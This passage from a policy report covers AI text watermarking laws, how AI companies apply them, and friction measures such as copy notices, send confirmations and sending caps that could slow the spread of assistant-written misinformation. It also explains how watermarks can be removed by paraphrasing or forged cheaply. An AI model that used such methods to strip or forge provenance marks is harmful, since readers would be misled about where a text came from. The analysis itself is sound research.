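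The Chinese rules also cover platforms, which Article 50 mostly leaves alone. A platform must check the metadata of posted files and label content for readers when the metadata or the user identifies it as AI-generated, or when the platform finds other signs of AI generation. It must also write its own name or code and a content number into the file's metadata. This record of where a file appeared is the closest any of these laws comes to propagation metadata, but it doesn't count hops, and it is lost when someone copies the text into a chat.

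California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024 and later amended to start on 2 August 2026, covers images, video and audio but not text. Companies whose AI systems have more than a million monthly users must put a hidden mark in that content, let users add a visible one, and offer a free detector. From 2027, large platforms must also look for standard provenance data and show it to users. The garlic message is text, so it would reach readers unmarked.

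South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to indicate when generative AI produced an output, including text. A French criminal law comes closer to regulating sharing. DLA Piper describes it as punishing people who spread AI-generated content that represents an identifiable person's image or words without consent, unless the artificial origin is obvious or disclosed. It might apply if the garlic message contained an invented recording of a well-known heart specialist, but it wouldn't apply to the message as the man wrote it, because it quotes nobody.

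The table compares the three most detailed laws on the measures that could affect how text spreads.

| Does the law require this for text? | EU AI Act | China | California |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden mark | Yes | In files | No |
| Visible label | On some published text | Yes, with exceptions | No |
| Platforms must check for marks | No | Yes | From 2027, if the text has standard provenance data |
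| Count of hops | No | No | No |
| Sending limit | No | No | No |
| Pause before sharing | No | No | No |

### What the companies mark in December 2026

The companies interpret the same European duty differently. Anthropic marks text from supported Claude models wherever it offers them, including through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The company says it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the watermark by region and is still evaluating other approaches. The worldwide scope is therefore partly due to a technical limit, and Anthropic could narrow it later.

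OpenAI chose not to turn on watermarks by default worldwide. Rijo reports that on 5 October 2026 the company announced them for eligible ChatGPT users in the EU on all plans, and for Codex, its coding assistant, "over the coming weeks". Businesses that use OpenAI's models in their own software through its API can switch the watermark on anywhere in the world, but it is off by default. On 6 November the technology blog TIMEWELL (2026) could not confirm that the watermark had reached individual users.

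Google started watermarking first. InfoQ (2026) reports that Google has built SynthID into the systems that run Gemini and has published code that lets others watermark text from their own models. Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) says that Anthropic's watermark upset many people even though Google already appeared to be doing something similar. Google opened its detector to early testers in May 2025, with a waiting list for journalists and researchers. Mistral did not publish Keyrings until December 2026, the month the transition period ended.

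| System | Text that it marks | User's choice | Who can run the detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude (Anthropic) | All text from supported models, worldwide | Anthropic describes no way to opt out | Eligible organisations, and businesses that must check their own Claude text |
| ChatGPT and Codex (OpenAI) | Eligible text in the EU | On by default | Researchers and expert organisations that OpenAI approves |
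| OpenAI's API | Text from some models, worldwide | Off unless the business turns it on | Same as for ChatGPT |
| Gemini (Google) | Gemini's text | Unclear | Testers whom Google admits |
| Models with open weights | Depends on who runs the model | Whoever runs the model decides | Whoever holds that operator's key |

The law is hardest to apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company that offers one as a chatbot in the EU has the same marking duty as OpenAI. It can use Google's published code, or textGrain once OpenAI releases it as open source, as it plans to. But someone who runs the model on a home computer can leave the watermark out. Information Age quotes an academic, Dr Thomson, who expects technically skilled users to edit their text or switch to models without watermarks, while ordinary users carry on as before.

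Whether a message that crosses borders carries a watermark can depend on which assistant the sender used. If the man lives in Toronto and drafts the message with ChatGPT, the text carries no watermark by default, even if he sends it to a cousin in Lisbon. If he uses a current Claude model, it carries one. If he lives in Lisbon, both assistants should mark the text, provided OpenAI has finished its rollout.

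The cousin can't check the text in any of these cases, although both companies let anyone check an image. On 2 December, the day the transition period ended, Byrne reported in *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (2026) that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who proposed an early text watermark while working at OpenAI, was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public still had no effective detector. Ball calls the result "Machine-Only Transparency", in which a company can comply fully with Article 50(2) while a friend who receives a marked picture in a group chat learns nothing from the mark.

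### Rules about disclosure, with one link to spread

The Commission describes the purpose of Article 50 as addressing "risks of deception and manipulation" and protecting the integrity of the information ecosystem, which the rules do by requiring disclosure of where content came from. According to DLA Piper, the Code states that a label indicates a text's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness. Article 50's requirements don't depend on how many people a text reaches, so a company has the same duty to mark a cover letter that one employer will read as a rumour that a million people will forward.

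The AI Act mentions scale in its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its aims but aren't binding on their own. Recital 133 gives the risk of "misinformation and manipulation at scale" as a reason for requiring marks. According to Recital 120, marks should also help very large platforms meet their duties under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, by making it easier to identify and reduce the risks from spreading AI-generated content. OpenAI similarly argues in *Supporting Europe's work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) that provenance signals can make disinformation campaigns easier to detect.

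Marks could help slow spread under EU law, but the relevant duties fall on platforms. The Digital Services Act requires the largest ones to assess how their services could amplify illegal content, or content that breaks their own rules, and spread it quickly and widely, and to take reasonable steps to reduce the risks they find. They could check for watermarks if they had access to the detectors, and respond with friction such as a pause or a limit on resharing, but the law leaves the choice of measures largely to them. It doesn't require AI companies to do any of this inside their assistants. The platform duties also don't cover private messages, such as those in the family chat where the garlic message starts.

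## At which points could an assistant slow the spread of its text, and how much would that achieve?

Any steps an AI company takes to slow the spread of its assistant's text are voluntary, and some need a platform's help. Somebody could step in at five points as the garlic message spreads.

| Point | What the system there can see | Who has to act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The man asks for several versions | His requests and every draft | The AI company |
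| He copies or shares the text | The whole text, but not where a pasted copy goes | The AI company |
| An agent sends it for him | The text and the list of recipients | The AI company, and the email or chat service if it sets limits too |
| A platform checks for the origin mark | The posts, and the mark if it has a detector | The AI company and the platform |
| The platform pauses marked messages | The mark and, on some platforms, the number of hops | The AI company and the platform |

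### Many versions of one message

People running a campaign want many wordings of the same claim, because platforms can easily find identical copies. The user whom OpenAI linked to Rybar got seven tweets from a single prompt. An AI company sees each draft as its model writes it, so it could compare an account's recent outputs and stop the account after, say, 50 versions of one message in a day.

That cap would not have affected the Rybar user, and a cap low enough to do so would also stop someone who wants eight versions of a wedding toast. Some businesses send thousands of nearly identical delivery notices, so they would need a higher limit, and a campaign could pose as one of them. No sensible cap would affect the man with the garlic message, who asks for one version for his family and perhaps a shorter one for his walking club.

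### A prompt when the text leaves

When the man presses the copy button, the assistant could show him a notice such as "This message tells people to stop taking prescribed tablets. Check with a pharmacist before you send it." Unlike WhatsApp, the assistant has the full text, so the company could show the notice only for risky claims and not for cover letters, much as TikTok paused only the videos that fact-checkers couldn't confirm. The model would have to recognise the claim as risky, and it would sometimes be wrong.

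The man could avoid the notice by retyping the message or photographing the screen.

Nobody appears to have published a trial of friction before sharing inside an AI assistant. The nearest evidence concerns writing. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) had 24 people write paragraphs of 50 to 80 words with an ordinary chatbot, with no AI, and with six versions of the chatbot that were harder to use. Two of these versions made copying harder. One disabled copy and paste and hid each reply behind a cover that lifted for 15 seconds at a time. The other blurred the reply unless the user held down four keys at the corners of the keyboard, which left no hand free to select text.

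People using the ordinary chatbot finished in 3.15 minutes on average. All six versions with friction took longer than both the ordinary chatbot and writing without AI. They also increased people's workload, and the 15-second cover was among the most frustrating. One participant called losing the text before finishing it "a waste of time". But people felt more ownership of what they wrote, by 1.21 points on a five-point scale with the 15-second cover and by 1.00 with the four keys.

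Some participants found ways around the friction. One version required prompts of at least 20 words, and a participant padded short requests with strings of repeated letters. When the text kept disappearing, others asked for shorter replies they could take in at once. Another participant said of the 15-second cover, "I just wrote it myself."

That reaction would be a problem for the garlic message. If the man rewrote the draft in his own words, he would keep the claim but remove most of the watermark, and he might feel more attached to the message. Chen and Gero didn't study what people did with their finished text, so their results can't show whether a copying barrier reduces sharing. *Who Thinks First?* (2026), an experiment on essay writing, also restricted the clipboard, but only to stop participants from using other chatbots.

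Blocking copying is also much harsher than showing a notice once. Chen and Gero rejected long waiting times as out of proportion to a chatbot's short exchanges, and a company would probably object to anything that delays every copy for the same reason.

### Deterring people once or at every hop

Suppose a notice at the copy button deters one person in ten, and 100 people each have an assistant write a false message for them. If the reproduction number R is 0.9, each message that gets out is shared by 10 people on average, counting the first. Without the notice, that makes 1,000 sharers. With it, ten people give up and the other 90 messages spread as before, which makes 900 sharers, a 10% reduction.

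Suppose instead that the platform shows a notice each time someone forwards a message, and this also deters one person in ten. All 100 messages get out, but R falls to 0.81, so each reaches about 5.3 sharers. The total is 526 sharers, a fall of 47%. With both notices, it would be 474.

The assistant gets the smaller figure because it is present only at the start. If s people send a message, the expected total is

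s / (1 − R)

and a notice in the assistant can lower only s. When the man's sister forwards the message, she uses WhatsApp and never opens the assistant, so nothing in it can make her reconsider. A more persuasive notice doesn't close the gap. If it deterred 24% of people, the fall in sharing that TikTok reported, the total would drop by 24% when only the assistant showed it and by 68% when the platform showed it at every hop.

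The gap does depend on R. If friction deters a proportion c of sharers at every hop, the total falls by

cR / (1 − R + cR)

The table uses this formula with c at 10%.

| R | Average sharers per message without friction | Fall in sharers, assistant only | Fall in sharers, every later hop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10% | 9% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 10% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10% | 47% |
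| 0.95 | 20 | 10% | 66% |

Friction works better at the assistant when R is below about 0.53. Most messages that people write with an assistant are probably in that range, since few recipients forward an ordinary email. Scams and threats are too, and they cause harm without being forwarded. But scammers know what their messages are for, so a notice would deter far fewer than one in ten of them. Refusing to write the message would do more.

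When R is above 1, a notice in the assistant achieves very little, because any one of the 90 remaining cascades might reach most of the people who would ever share the message.

The percentages in both columns are probably too high because other people may reshare more, as the remaining users did after the bans that Verdolotti and colleagues simulated.

The assistant would have more influence if people also used one to pass messages on, for example to translate a message for a cousin or have an agent forward it. If one forward in five went through an assistant that showed the same notice, R would fall from 0.9 to 0.882. Together with the notice at the start, that would cut total sharers from 1,000 to about 763, or by 24%. This is still half the reduction the platform could achieve alone.

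A share link is another partial exception, because the company could show a notice to everyone who opens the page, however many times the link has been forwarded. It could not do this for people who see only text copied from the page.

### When an agent does the sending

When an assistant acts as an agent, the AI company's software handles the recipients as well as the text, so it can step in before a message is sent. Claude gained the ability to send email through Gmail in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude asks by default before it sends, replies to or forwards an email. In Auto mode, it can do so without asking unless an automated check flags the action as risky, and Anthropic warns that the check can miss some risky actions. 9to5Google's *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval* drew attention to this ability to send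 without asking. In companies that use Claude, the account's owner decides whether staff can turn off the approval request. ChatGPT can also send email through connected Gmail and Outlook accounts, according to TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*.

If the man told such an agent to email the garlic message to his 40 contacts, a request for confirmation could make him think again. How often it would do so is unknown, but Anthropic has published figures on a different kind of approval. It reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users of its coding agent reject only 3% of requests to approve a single action, but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. About 62% of users had at some point chosen "don't ask again" for commands that the agent runs on their computer, or bypassed the permission system altogether.

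People who approve a command are judging whether it is safe for their own machine, and those who reject a plan may only want changes to it. Still, the gap between 3% and 39% suggests how to design a confirmation for sending. The man would probably approve 40 separate requests quickly. A single card that listed all 40 recipients and noted that the message advises people to stop taking their tablets would give him something to judge. If the card worked no better than the coding requests, it would stop 3% of messages, and the 1,000 sharers in the earlier example would become 970.

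The confirmation would miss everything the man himself sends. It would also miss campaigns, whose operators want the messages to go out and would turn the confirmation off.

### Caps on sending

A rate limit doesn't rely on people changing their minds, so it can affect those who fully intend to send. It also separates ordinary users from bulk senders without anyone having to read their messages. Suppose an agent can email at most 50 new recipients a day. The man with 40 contacts never reaches the limit. A campaign that emails 5,000 people a day needs 100 accounts, which costs more if each account needs its own phone number or subscription.

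A cap on messages makes sense for agents in particular because an agent can continue all night, while a person who writes to strangers by hand gets tired after a few dozen messages. But a cap reduces only the number of people who receive a message directly from the agent. Halving that number would roughly halve the number of cascades, without changing how each one grows.

The limits that companies publish mostly serve purposes other than slowing the spread of text. ChatGPT's agent mode, launched in 2025, allowed 40 messages a month on the Plus plan and 400 on the Pro plan, according to OpenAI. Each message was an instruction from the user to the agent, so a single message could have covered a long mailing list. OpenAI has since withdrawn agent mode and refers users to a newer product, ChatGPT Work. For Claude's emails, Anthropic's help page mentions only the limits that Google sets for software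 that connects to Gmail.

Google began revising those limits in May 2026 for agents and other software. It wanted to prevent abuse and accidental large-scale data leaks, and expected fewer than 1% of active developers to need more than the standard allowance. Each action uses up units, and according to Nylas, which sells software for connecting to email accounts, reading a message takes 20 and sending one takes 100. The daily threshold is 80 million units per project, enough to send 800,000 emails. A project usually means a whole application with all its users, and Google plans to charge for use above the threshold, so the limit works more as a price than as a cap.

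Gmail's own sending limit for each account matters more for a single user. My AskAI, a company that writes about customer-support software, puts it at 500 emails a day, or 2,000 for paid accounts. That is too high to affect the man, but it would affect an operator with one account.

The strictest cap is on InboxAPI, a small service that gives AI agents their own email addresses and allows each account only five recipients outside the service. A cap per account does little if it is easy to open more accounts, and InboxAPI also advertises "unlimited, programmable identity creation". An operator who needs 500 recipients could try to create 100 accounts.

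No company appears to have measured whether its cap on an assistant or agent changed how far anything spread. Some theory supports caps, though it concerns people passing messages on. *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media* describes a model by Jackson and colleagues in which messages change slightly each time someone shares them. In that model, limiting either the number of hops or the number of recipients at each hop raised the ratio of true messages to false ones. The assumption that messages change may become more realistic if people have assistants reword what they forward.

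### What email does with origin

Email is the best example of receivers acting on information about origin at scale. Since February 2024, Gmail has set extra conditions for anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, these bulk senders must prove which internet domain their messages come from, using a public list of the servers allowed to send for the domain (SPF), a cryptographic signature on each message (DKIM), and a public policy for messages that fail the checks (DMARC). Their marketing emails need a one-click unsubscribe option, and they must keep the share of messages that recipients report as spam below 0.3%.

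Gmail first slows senders who break the authentication rules and returns an error that identifies the failed check. It can then permanently reject their messages, and it has enforced the rules more strictly since November 2025. Splitting traffic within the same main domain doesn't help much, because Google adds up all messages from that domain, and a sender who reaches the threshold once permanently counts as a bulk sender.

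In 2022, Google began requiring some form of authentication from every sender. Kumaran (2023), in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, reported that the number of unauthenticated messages then fell by 75%. After the 2024 rules, it fell by a further 65%, or 265 billion messages, and 50% more bulk senders followed good security practice, according to tech360.tv. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* gives the same figures and attributes them to Google, which gave them to *Forbes*. If the 65% and the 265 billion cover the same months, roughly 140 billion unauthenticated messages still went out.

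These are Google's own figures, with no comparison group, and they count messages without proof of origin. They don't show how many scams or falsehoods disappeared. Spammers can authenticate their domains too, though Gmail can then link complaints to those domains.

This example doesn't carry over easily to text from an assistant. Gmail can reject bulk email that lacks authentication because every honest bulk sender can add it. WhatsApp couldn't treat text without a watermark as suspect, because people's own writing has none. The DKIM signature also identifies a domain whose mail Gmail can block, and anyone can check the signature against a public record. Claude's watermark identifies only Anthropic, not the customer, as InfoQ notes, and few people can check it.

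Google's rules also cover some forwarding. When a server relays an email automatically, the original checks often fail, so Google requires each server to record the results it found in the email's headers. These headers resemble propagation metadata, but they track machines rather than people. If the man's sister forwards an email herself, it leaves as a new message from her own account.

The garlic message would pass all of these checks, because Claude would send it through the man's own Gmail account, with valid authentication, to 40 people who know him. The rules would have more effect on a service such as InboxAPI, whose agents share a few domains. If the agents on one domain together sent 5,000 messages a day, Google would treat the domain as one bulk sender, and complaints about a few abusive agents could hurt delivery for everybody else. So an agent service has a commercial reason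 to limit its users, and AI companies don't have that reason when their users paste text into a chat.

### A pause set off by the origin mark

A platform handles a message each time it is forwarded, so it could check for a watermark showing that an assistant wrote the text and display a notice before anyone passed it on. Platforms can already build such checks into their systems for images and audio, because OpenAI offers them as a service to developers, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). For text, the list of organisations that may use Claude's detector doesn't include social networks, though Anthropic plans to widen access over time.

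If a detector finds the mark in 80% of texts as long as the garlic message, the pause would have a good chance of working on that message. Every forwarded copy has the same words, so the detector recognises either all of them or none. With a notice that deters one sharer in ten, the average cascade would shrink from 10 sharers to 5.3 when the detector finds the mark and stay at 10 when it doesn't. The average across both cases is 6.2 sharers, a fall of 38%.

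But most false messages may not have a mark. If an assistant with a watermark had worded one false message in five, the same pause would reduce the sharing of all false messages by about 8%, compared with 47% if the platform showed the notice before every forward. The mark only determines which messages get a pause, based on whether an assistant worded them, not whether they are true. WhatsApp's hop count is a better trigger for slowing spread, because it identifies messages that are already being forwarded, and the app has it without help from an AI company.

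When marks are rare, many of the detector's flags would also be wrong. But Phan and colleagues point out that the evidence a platform needs depends on what it does with a flag. A mistaken pause delays someone by a few seconds, so a platform could accept error rates that would be indefensible for a ban.

*Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media* simulated prompts that slowed resharing and could also teach people to recognise quality. The average quality of posts was highest when friction stopped about one attempted reshare in ten, and it rose by more than a third if everyone learned. More friction didn't raise it further, because it also stopped the people who had learned to choose well. A notice that appeared only on marked messages would have the advantage of being infrequent, but it would teach people to notice AI writing, while the improvement in the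 model came from learning to recognise quality.

### Moving to a tool without friction

Every measure inside an assistant works only if the man keeps using that assistant. If half of the people deterred by the notice sent their message another way, the notice would reduce the number of sharers by 5% instead of 10%. The man wouldn't need a different assistant to do this, because the garlic message is short enough to type himself.

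Evidence about switching between assistants is thin. The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught* reported in 2024 that OpenAI had been ready to release a text watermark for about a year but was divided over whether to do so. Some users had said in a survey that they would use ChatGPT less if it marked its text. People don't always do what they say they will, and many may have worried that teachers or employers would use a detector against them. A user who fears exposure has a stronger reason to leave than one who sees an occasional notice about medicines.

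A legal requirement lowers each company's risk of losing users, because its competitors have to add the same feature. The EU requires every provider to mark its output, so a user in Lisbon who leaves ChatGPT to avoid the watermark should find one in Claude and Gemini too. No law requires notices at the copy button or limits on sending, so a company that adds them on its own could lose users to rivals that don't.

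Notices and caps are harder to apply to open-weight models, because people who run them can leave these out as easily as a watermark. Phan and colleagues describe attempts to build the mark into the model itself, for instance by training it to write marked text without extra software. Further training can weaken such a mark, as can merging the model with another. A user's own computer could also send the messages, using software like OpenClaw, a framework mentioned by InboxAPI that connects agents to dozens of messaging channels. The company behind the model would then see at most a request for some text.

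The people who send the most text are the most likely to set up their own model to avoid an assistant's friction. An operator with hundreds of accounts might do it to avoid a cap, but someone with one message for the family won't do it to avoid a notice. So friction inside an assistant would mostly affect casual sharers.

Switching platforms is much harder than switching assistants. The man can change his assistant in a minute, but his family is on WhatsApp, where forwarding limits apply. An operator with an open-weight model still needs accounts on a social network, or a domain from which Gmail accepts email. Those services' limits apply whichever model wrote the text.

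## What would friction and marking cost the people who use AI assistants?

Determined senders can stop using an assistant that slows them down, so most of the burden of friction would fall on ordinary users. It would take some of their time and affect their autonomy, meaning their control over their own decisions, though the effect on autonomy differs a good deal between measures.

### Four effects on a user's choices

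A cap on sending stops the man's agent from emailing anyone else once it has emailed its daily limit of people, however good his reasons. A pause only delays the email. An accuracy prompt takes almost no time, but it directs his attention to a question he may not have been asking. A watermark instead discloses something about how he worked, possibly months later, to people he has never met.

The table ranks the measures by how easily a user can refuse them, starting with the easiest.

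| Measure | Effect on the user | What it takes to refuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy prompt | Steers attention | Ignoring it |
| Pause or confirmation | Delays | One click, or a setting such as "Always allow" |
| Forwarding limit | Delays people with many chats | Forwarding again, or pasting the text as a new message |
| Text watermark | Discloses | Rewriting most of the text, or changing assistant |
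| Cap on sending | Removes an option | Waiting, or using another account or service |

A cap is the hardest measure to refuse, but few people reach one. Claude's watermark applies to nearly everything that supported models write. It takes none of the user's time, so they have little reason to think about it until somebody else acts on the watermark.

### Does an accuracy prompt respect the person who sees it?

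*Nudge* (2008), by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, is the best-known defence of gentle steering. They define a nudge as something that predictably changes behaviour, is easy to avoid, and neither forbids any option nor much changes economic incentives. Putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria is a nudge, but banning cake is not. They argue that some steering is unavoidable, because a cafeteria has to put the food somewhere. Likewise, a company that makes copying instant has chosen a design that favours copying. Thaler and Sunstein also think designers should be willing to defend their nudges in public.

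The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch argue in *Debate: To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010) that people can keep all their options and still lose some control over how they weigh them. Many nudges rely on predictable weaknesses, such as the habit of accepting the default, so the choice partly reflects the designer's tactics. Giving people reasons doesn't have this effect. By this standard, a cafeteria may tell customers how much sugar is in the cake, but it should hesitate to exploit their tendency to take whatever comes first.

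The research on accuracy prompts mostly supports Thaler and Sunstein's description. In Pennycook and colleagues' surveys, people already said that accuracy mattered to them, and the prompts didn't change how much it mattered. If a prompt only reminds people of a standard they already hold, it helps them deliberate.

The researchers disguised the reminder as an unrelated question. That is harder to defend because people can't easily refuse an influence if they don't know its purpose. A notice that read "Is this true? Your family may act on it" would avoid that problem.

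Hausman and Welch's worry applies better to some pauses. Many people who abandoned a share at Facebook's COVID-19 box may only have wanted to close the box. To the extent that a pause works by annoying people, it doesn't engage their judgement.

### Slower warnings and harder typing

Suppose a woman who coordinates flood warnings for 30 neighbourhood WhatsApp groups receives a forwarded warning. She can pass it on to only one group at a time, which takes five minutes at ten seconds a round. If she pastes the words into a new message, she can reach five groups at a time and finish in about one minute, but the warning loses the label showing that she didn't write it. The forwarding limit therefore gives a careful person a reason to remove a provenance signal.

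A five-minute delay rarely matters when a river takes hours to rise, though it might in a fire. WhatsApp's published figures don't show how many of the messages its limits held back were urgent.

Slower forwarding also hurts people with few other channels more than it hurts a large party, which can spread the work among its volunteers. How We Get To Next's *WhatsApp Wants You To Stop Sharing Fake Stories*, written in 2018, describes the app as a useful organising tool under censorship. Some researchers in India told the magazine that WhatsApp groups can give women and religious minorities much better access to public debate. The magazine also reports that India's ruling party created 6,000 groups for the 2017 elections in Uttar Pradesh alone.

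Friction can be much worse for disabled users than for others. Someone who can use only one hand could not operate Chen and Gero's four-key chatbot, and the version that showed text for only 15 seconds at a time would be hard for a slow reader to use. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the main international standard for accessible websites, ask designers to let users turn off, adjust or extend most time limits.

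No big assistant is likely to adopt anything so harsh. But even a mild barrier to copying is a problem for users who have no easy alternative. The man can type out 150 words about garlic in a few minutes, but someone who uses an assistant because typing is painful can't, so the same barrier is much harder for them to get around.

### When a correct detection leads to a wrong conclusion

Detectors that rely on writing style sometimes flag text written without AI, especially by people writing in a second language. OpenAI withdrew its own detector in 2023 because of low accuracy, according to Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text*. Watermark detectors make this mistake much less often, and a plain writing style doesn't make it more likely. The greater danger with watermarks is that people misread a correct result.

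A nursing student writes an essay in Tagalog and asks Claude to translate it. The argument is hers, but Claude chose every English word, so the essay carries a full watermark. If her classmate pastes the essay question into Claude and hands in the answer, a detector would give the same result for both essays.

Claude marks the student's translation, although European law doesn't require it to. According to Search Engine Journal's *Claude’s Watermark Confirms AI Output, Not Authorship*, the European Commission's final guidelines, dated 20 July 2026, list translation among the uses that companies need not mark. The student can't switch the mark off, but she could translate the essay with a tool that doesn't add one.

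Anthropic warns that a mark shows only that Claude may have processed a text. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* argues that the warning probably won't reach the professors, hiring managers and judges who need it, because they won't read a company's help pages before acting on a detector's result. This already matters for students, since Anthropic lists educational organisations among those that may apply to use its detector.

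Universities could reduce one source of error by setting thresholds carefully. *Watermark in the Classroom* (2025) treats small classes and small subgroups of students separately, because a threshold that suits most of a class may not suit a few students who write differently. Better thresholds wouldn't help the nursing student, though, because her result isn't an error.

A mark in a lawyer's brief could raise questions in one US court and none in the next. *Claude Leaves a Mark*, a note from the American law firm Holland & Hart, explains that some judges want lawyers to disclose any help from AI, others want them to certify that they have checked the material, and others rely on the ordinary rules. Lawyers may not know they are using Claude, because it also runs inside legal products such as Harvey and Legora.

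The firm advises lawyers to document how they used AI. This is sensible but gives honest users extra work. The student would need to keep her Tagalog draft to defend herself, while a classmate who wanted to cheat could paraphrase the answer until the mark disappeared.

Someone could also plant a mark on another person's writing. Search Engine Journal describes a 2024 study in which researchers at ETH Zurich sent queries to a watermarked model until they had learned enough to remove or forge its mark. This cost less than $50 and worked more than 80% of the time on average. The researchers didn't test Claude's watermark, and Milis and colleagues later found forgery almost impossible for attackers who could see only a detector's yes-or-no answer. A university that punished students because of a mark alone would be relying on the mark being that hard to forge.

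### What a detector reveals about the user

Neither Claude's watermark nor OpenAI's detector identifies the user. Anthropic adds that nobody could recover identifying information from its key, and according to Rijo, OpenAI's detector doesn't reveal prompts or conversations.

A mark that shows only that Claude processed a text protects anonymous writers much better than named ones. If a nurse sends a newspaper an unsigned letter about dangerous staffing levels, the mark can't identify her. But a student's essay has her name on it, so the mark is evidence about her.

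The mark might still help someone who was looking for her. If only three people on the ward use Claude, it narrows the search. The police could also learn from it which company to ask for records, and law enforcement can also apply for Anthropic's detector. The company might hold her conversation even if it didn't mark its text, but the police might not know to ask for it.

Checking a text can also mean sharing it with an AI company. Because the company keeps the watermark key, a teacher who tests a student's essay has to send the essay to the company. Anthropic's tool for checking files runs in the user's browser, and the file never leaves the device, according to Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude*, but that tool doesn't check text.

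### The protests against Claude's watermark

Anthropic disclosed its watermarking plans on 10 August 2026 in an update to a help page, according to PPC Land's *Claude text gains invisible watermarks across 5 Anthropic products*. Anthropic promised that readers wouldn't notice the mark and that it wouldn't change the meaning or quality of the text, but didn't explain how it worked. In *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text*, Barnes & Thornburg, another American law firm, interprets the quiet announcement as a sign that Anthropic saw the watermark as a legal requirement rather than a feature.

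Within days, dozens of people posted on X that they had cancelled their subscriptions over the watermark. 凤凰网's *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026), a Chinese report based on *Business Insider*'s coverage, says that some of them didn't want a lasting mark in their work and feared it would show up in client projects. Arturo Villarroya, who works in public policy, cancelled a plan that starts at $100 a month. He worried that the mark would remain in his own writing after Claude had only translated it, checked its spelling or corrected its citations, and that this could cause trouble in workplaces with strict rules on AI. Loupia's *Claude se met à marquer les textes de ses utilisateurs* (2026) describes other subscribers to the same plan who called the mark intrusive.

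In *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, the technology writer John Gruber (2026) objects to watermarking on principle, arguing that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing. "He leaped at the chance" and "He jumped at the opportunity" are close, but a careful writer would choose between them. Gruber accepts that a model has to trade quality against speed and cost, because all three matter to the user, whereas he sees a watermark as serving somebody else.

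Anthropic partly answered this in its fuller explanation, published on 14 August, because the watermark only replaces one random choice between acceptable words with another. The company cites the ratings of Gemini's replies and a controlled study in which people compared marked and unmarked answers side by side and saw no difference in quality. Gruber describes a system that makes words on a "green" list more likely, which fits a 2023 design better than Claude's. But his point about whose interests a tool should serve doesn't depend on that detail, and quality tests can't answer it.

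The protest seems to have been small. Anthropic told *Business Insider* within a week of the announcement that it had seen no rise in cancellations. OpenAI had reason to expect a stronger reaction, since almost 30% of ChatGPT users in its earlier survey said they would use the service less if it watermarked their text, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Scraps ChatGPT Watermarking Plans*.

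OpenAI was more cautious in October, when it made its text watermark the default only for users in the EU and left it optional for business customers. It said this regional approach would let it learn from feedback. It explained the method and published some of its detection rates immediately, whereas Anthropic's users had waited four days for an explanation.

### Ten harmful shares and 297 harmless ones

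The cost of a prompt depends heavily on how rare harmful messages are. Suppose that one share in 100 is harmful, and that a prompt deters 10% of harmful shares and 3% of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 shares, 100 are harmful and 9,900 are harmless. The prompt stops 10 of the harmful shares and 297 of the harmless ones, or about 30 harmless shares for each harmful one. In general, the number of harmless shares lost for each harmful one is

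(1 − h) × b / (h × a)

where h is the proportion of shares that are harmful, a the proportion of harmful shares that the prompt deters, and b the proportion of harmless shares that it deters.

Showing the prompt only when content looks risky changes this ratio a great deal. Suppose a model reads each text and flags 80% of the harmful shares and 5% of the harmless ones. Then 575 of the 10,000 shares trigger the prompt, 80 of them harmful. With the same deterrence rates, the prompt stops 8 harmful shares and about 15 harmless ones. The table compares this case with three in which everyone sees the prompt.

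| Harmful shares | Who sees the prompt | Harmful shares stopped | Harmless shares stopped | Harmless per harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | Everyone | 1 | 300 | 300 |
| 1 in 100 | Everyone | 10 | 297 | 30 |
| 1 in 10 | Everyone | 100 | 270 | 2.7 |
| 1 in 100 | Only people sharing text that looks risky | 8 | 15 | 1.9 |

The row for 1 in 1,000 may be closest to the situation at an assistant's copy button, since most copied text is probably cover letters, recipes and emails. The targeted prompt gives up a fifth of the benefit and removes about 95% of the cost. It also interrupts far fewer people. If the prompt takes three seconds to read, showing it to everyone takes more than eight hours of people's time over 10,000 shares, while the targeted prompt takes about half an hour.

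A platform can also target the prompt at heavily forwarded messages, which it can identify by hop count without reading them. In the Uttar Pradesh sample of such messages, about 20% were misinformation and 57% were ordinary content. For every 1,000 of them, the same prompt would stop 20 misinformation messages and about 17 ordinary ones.

These figures depend on a prompt that deters harmful shares more than three times as often as harmless ones. Accuracy prompts may be more selective, because Meta's adverts didn't measurably reduce the sharing of other posts, though they also stopped far fewer than 10% of the bad ones. A plain pause is less selective. If one share in 100 is harmful and the pause stops one share in five regardless of content, it stops 99 harmless shares for each harmful one.

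### What free-speech law would allow

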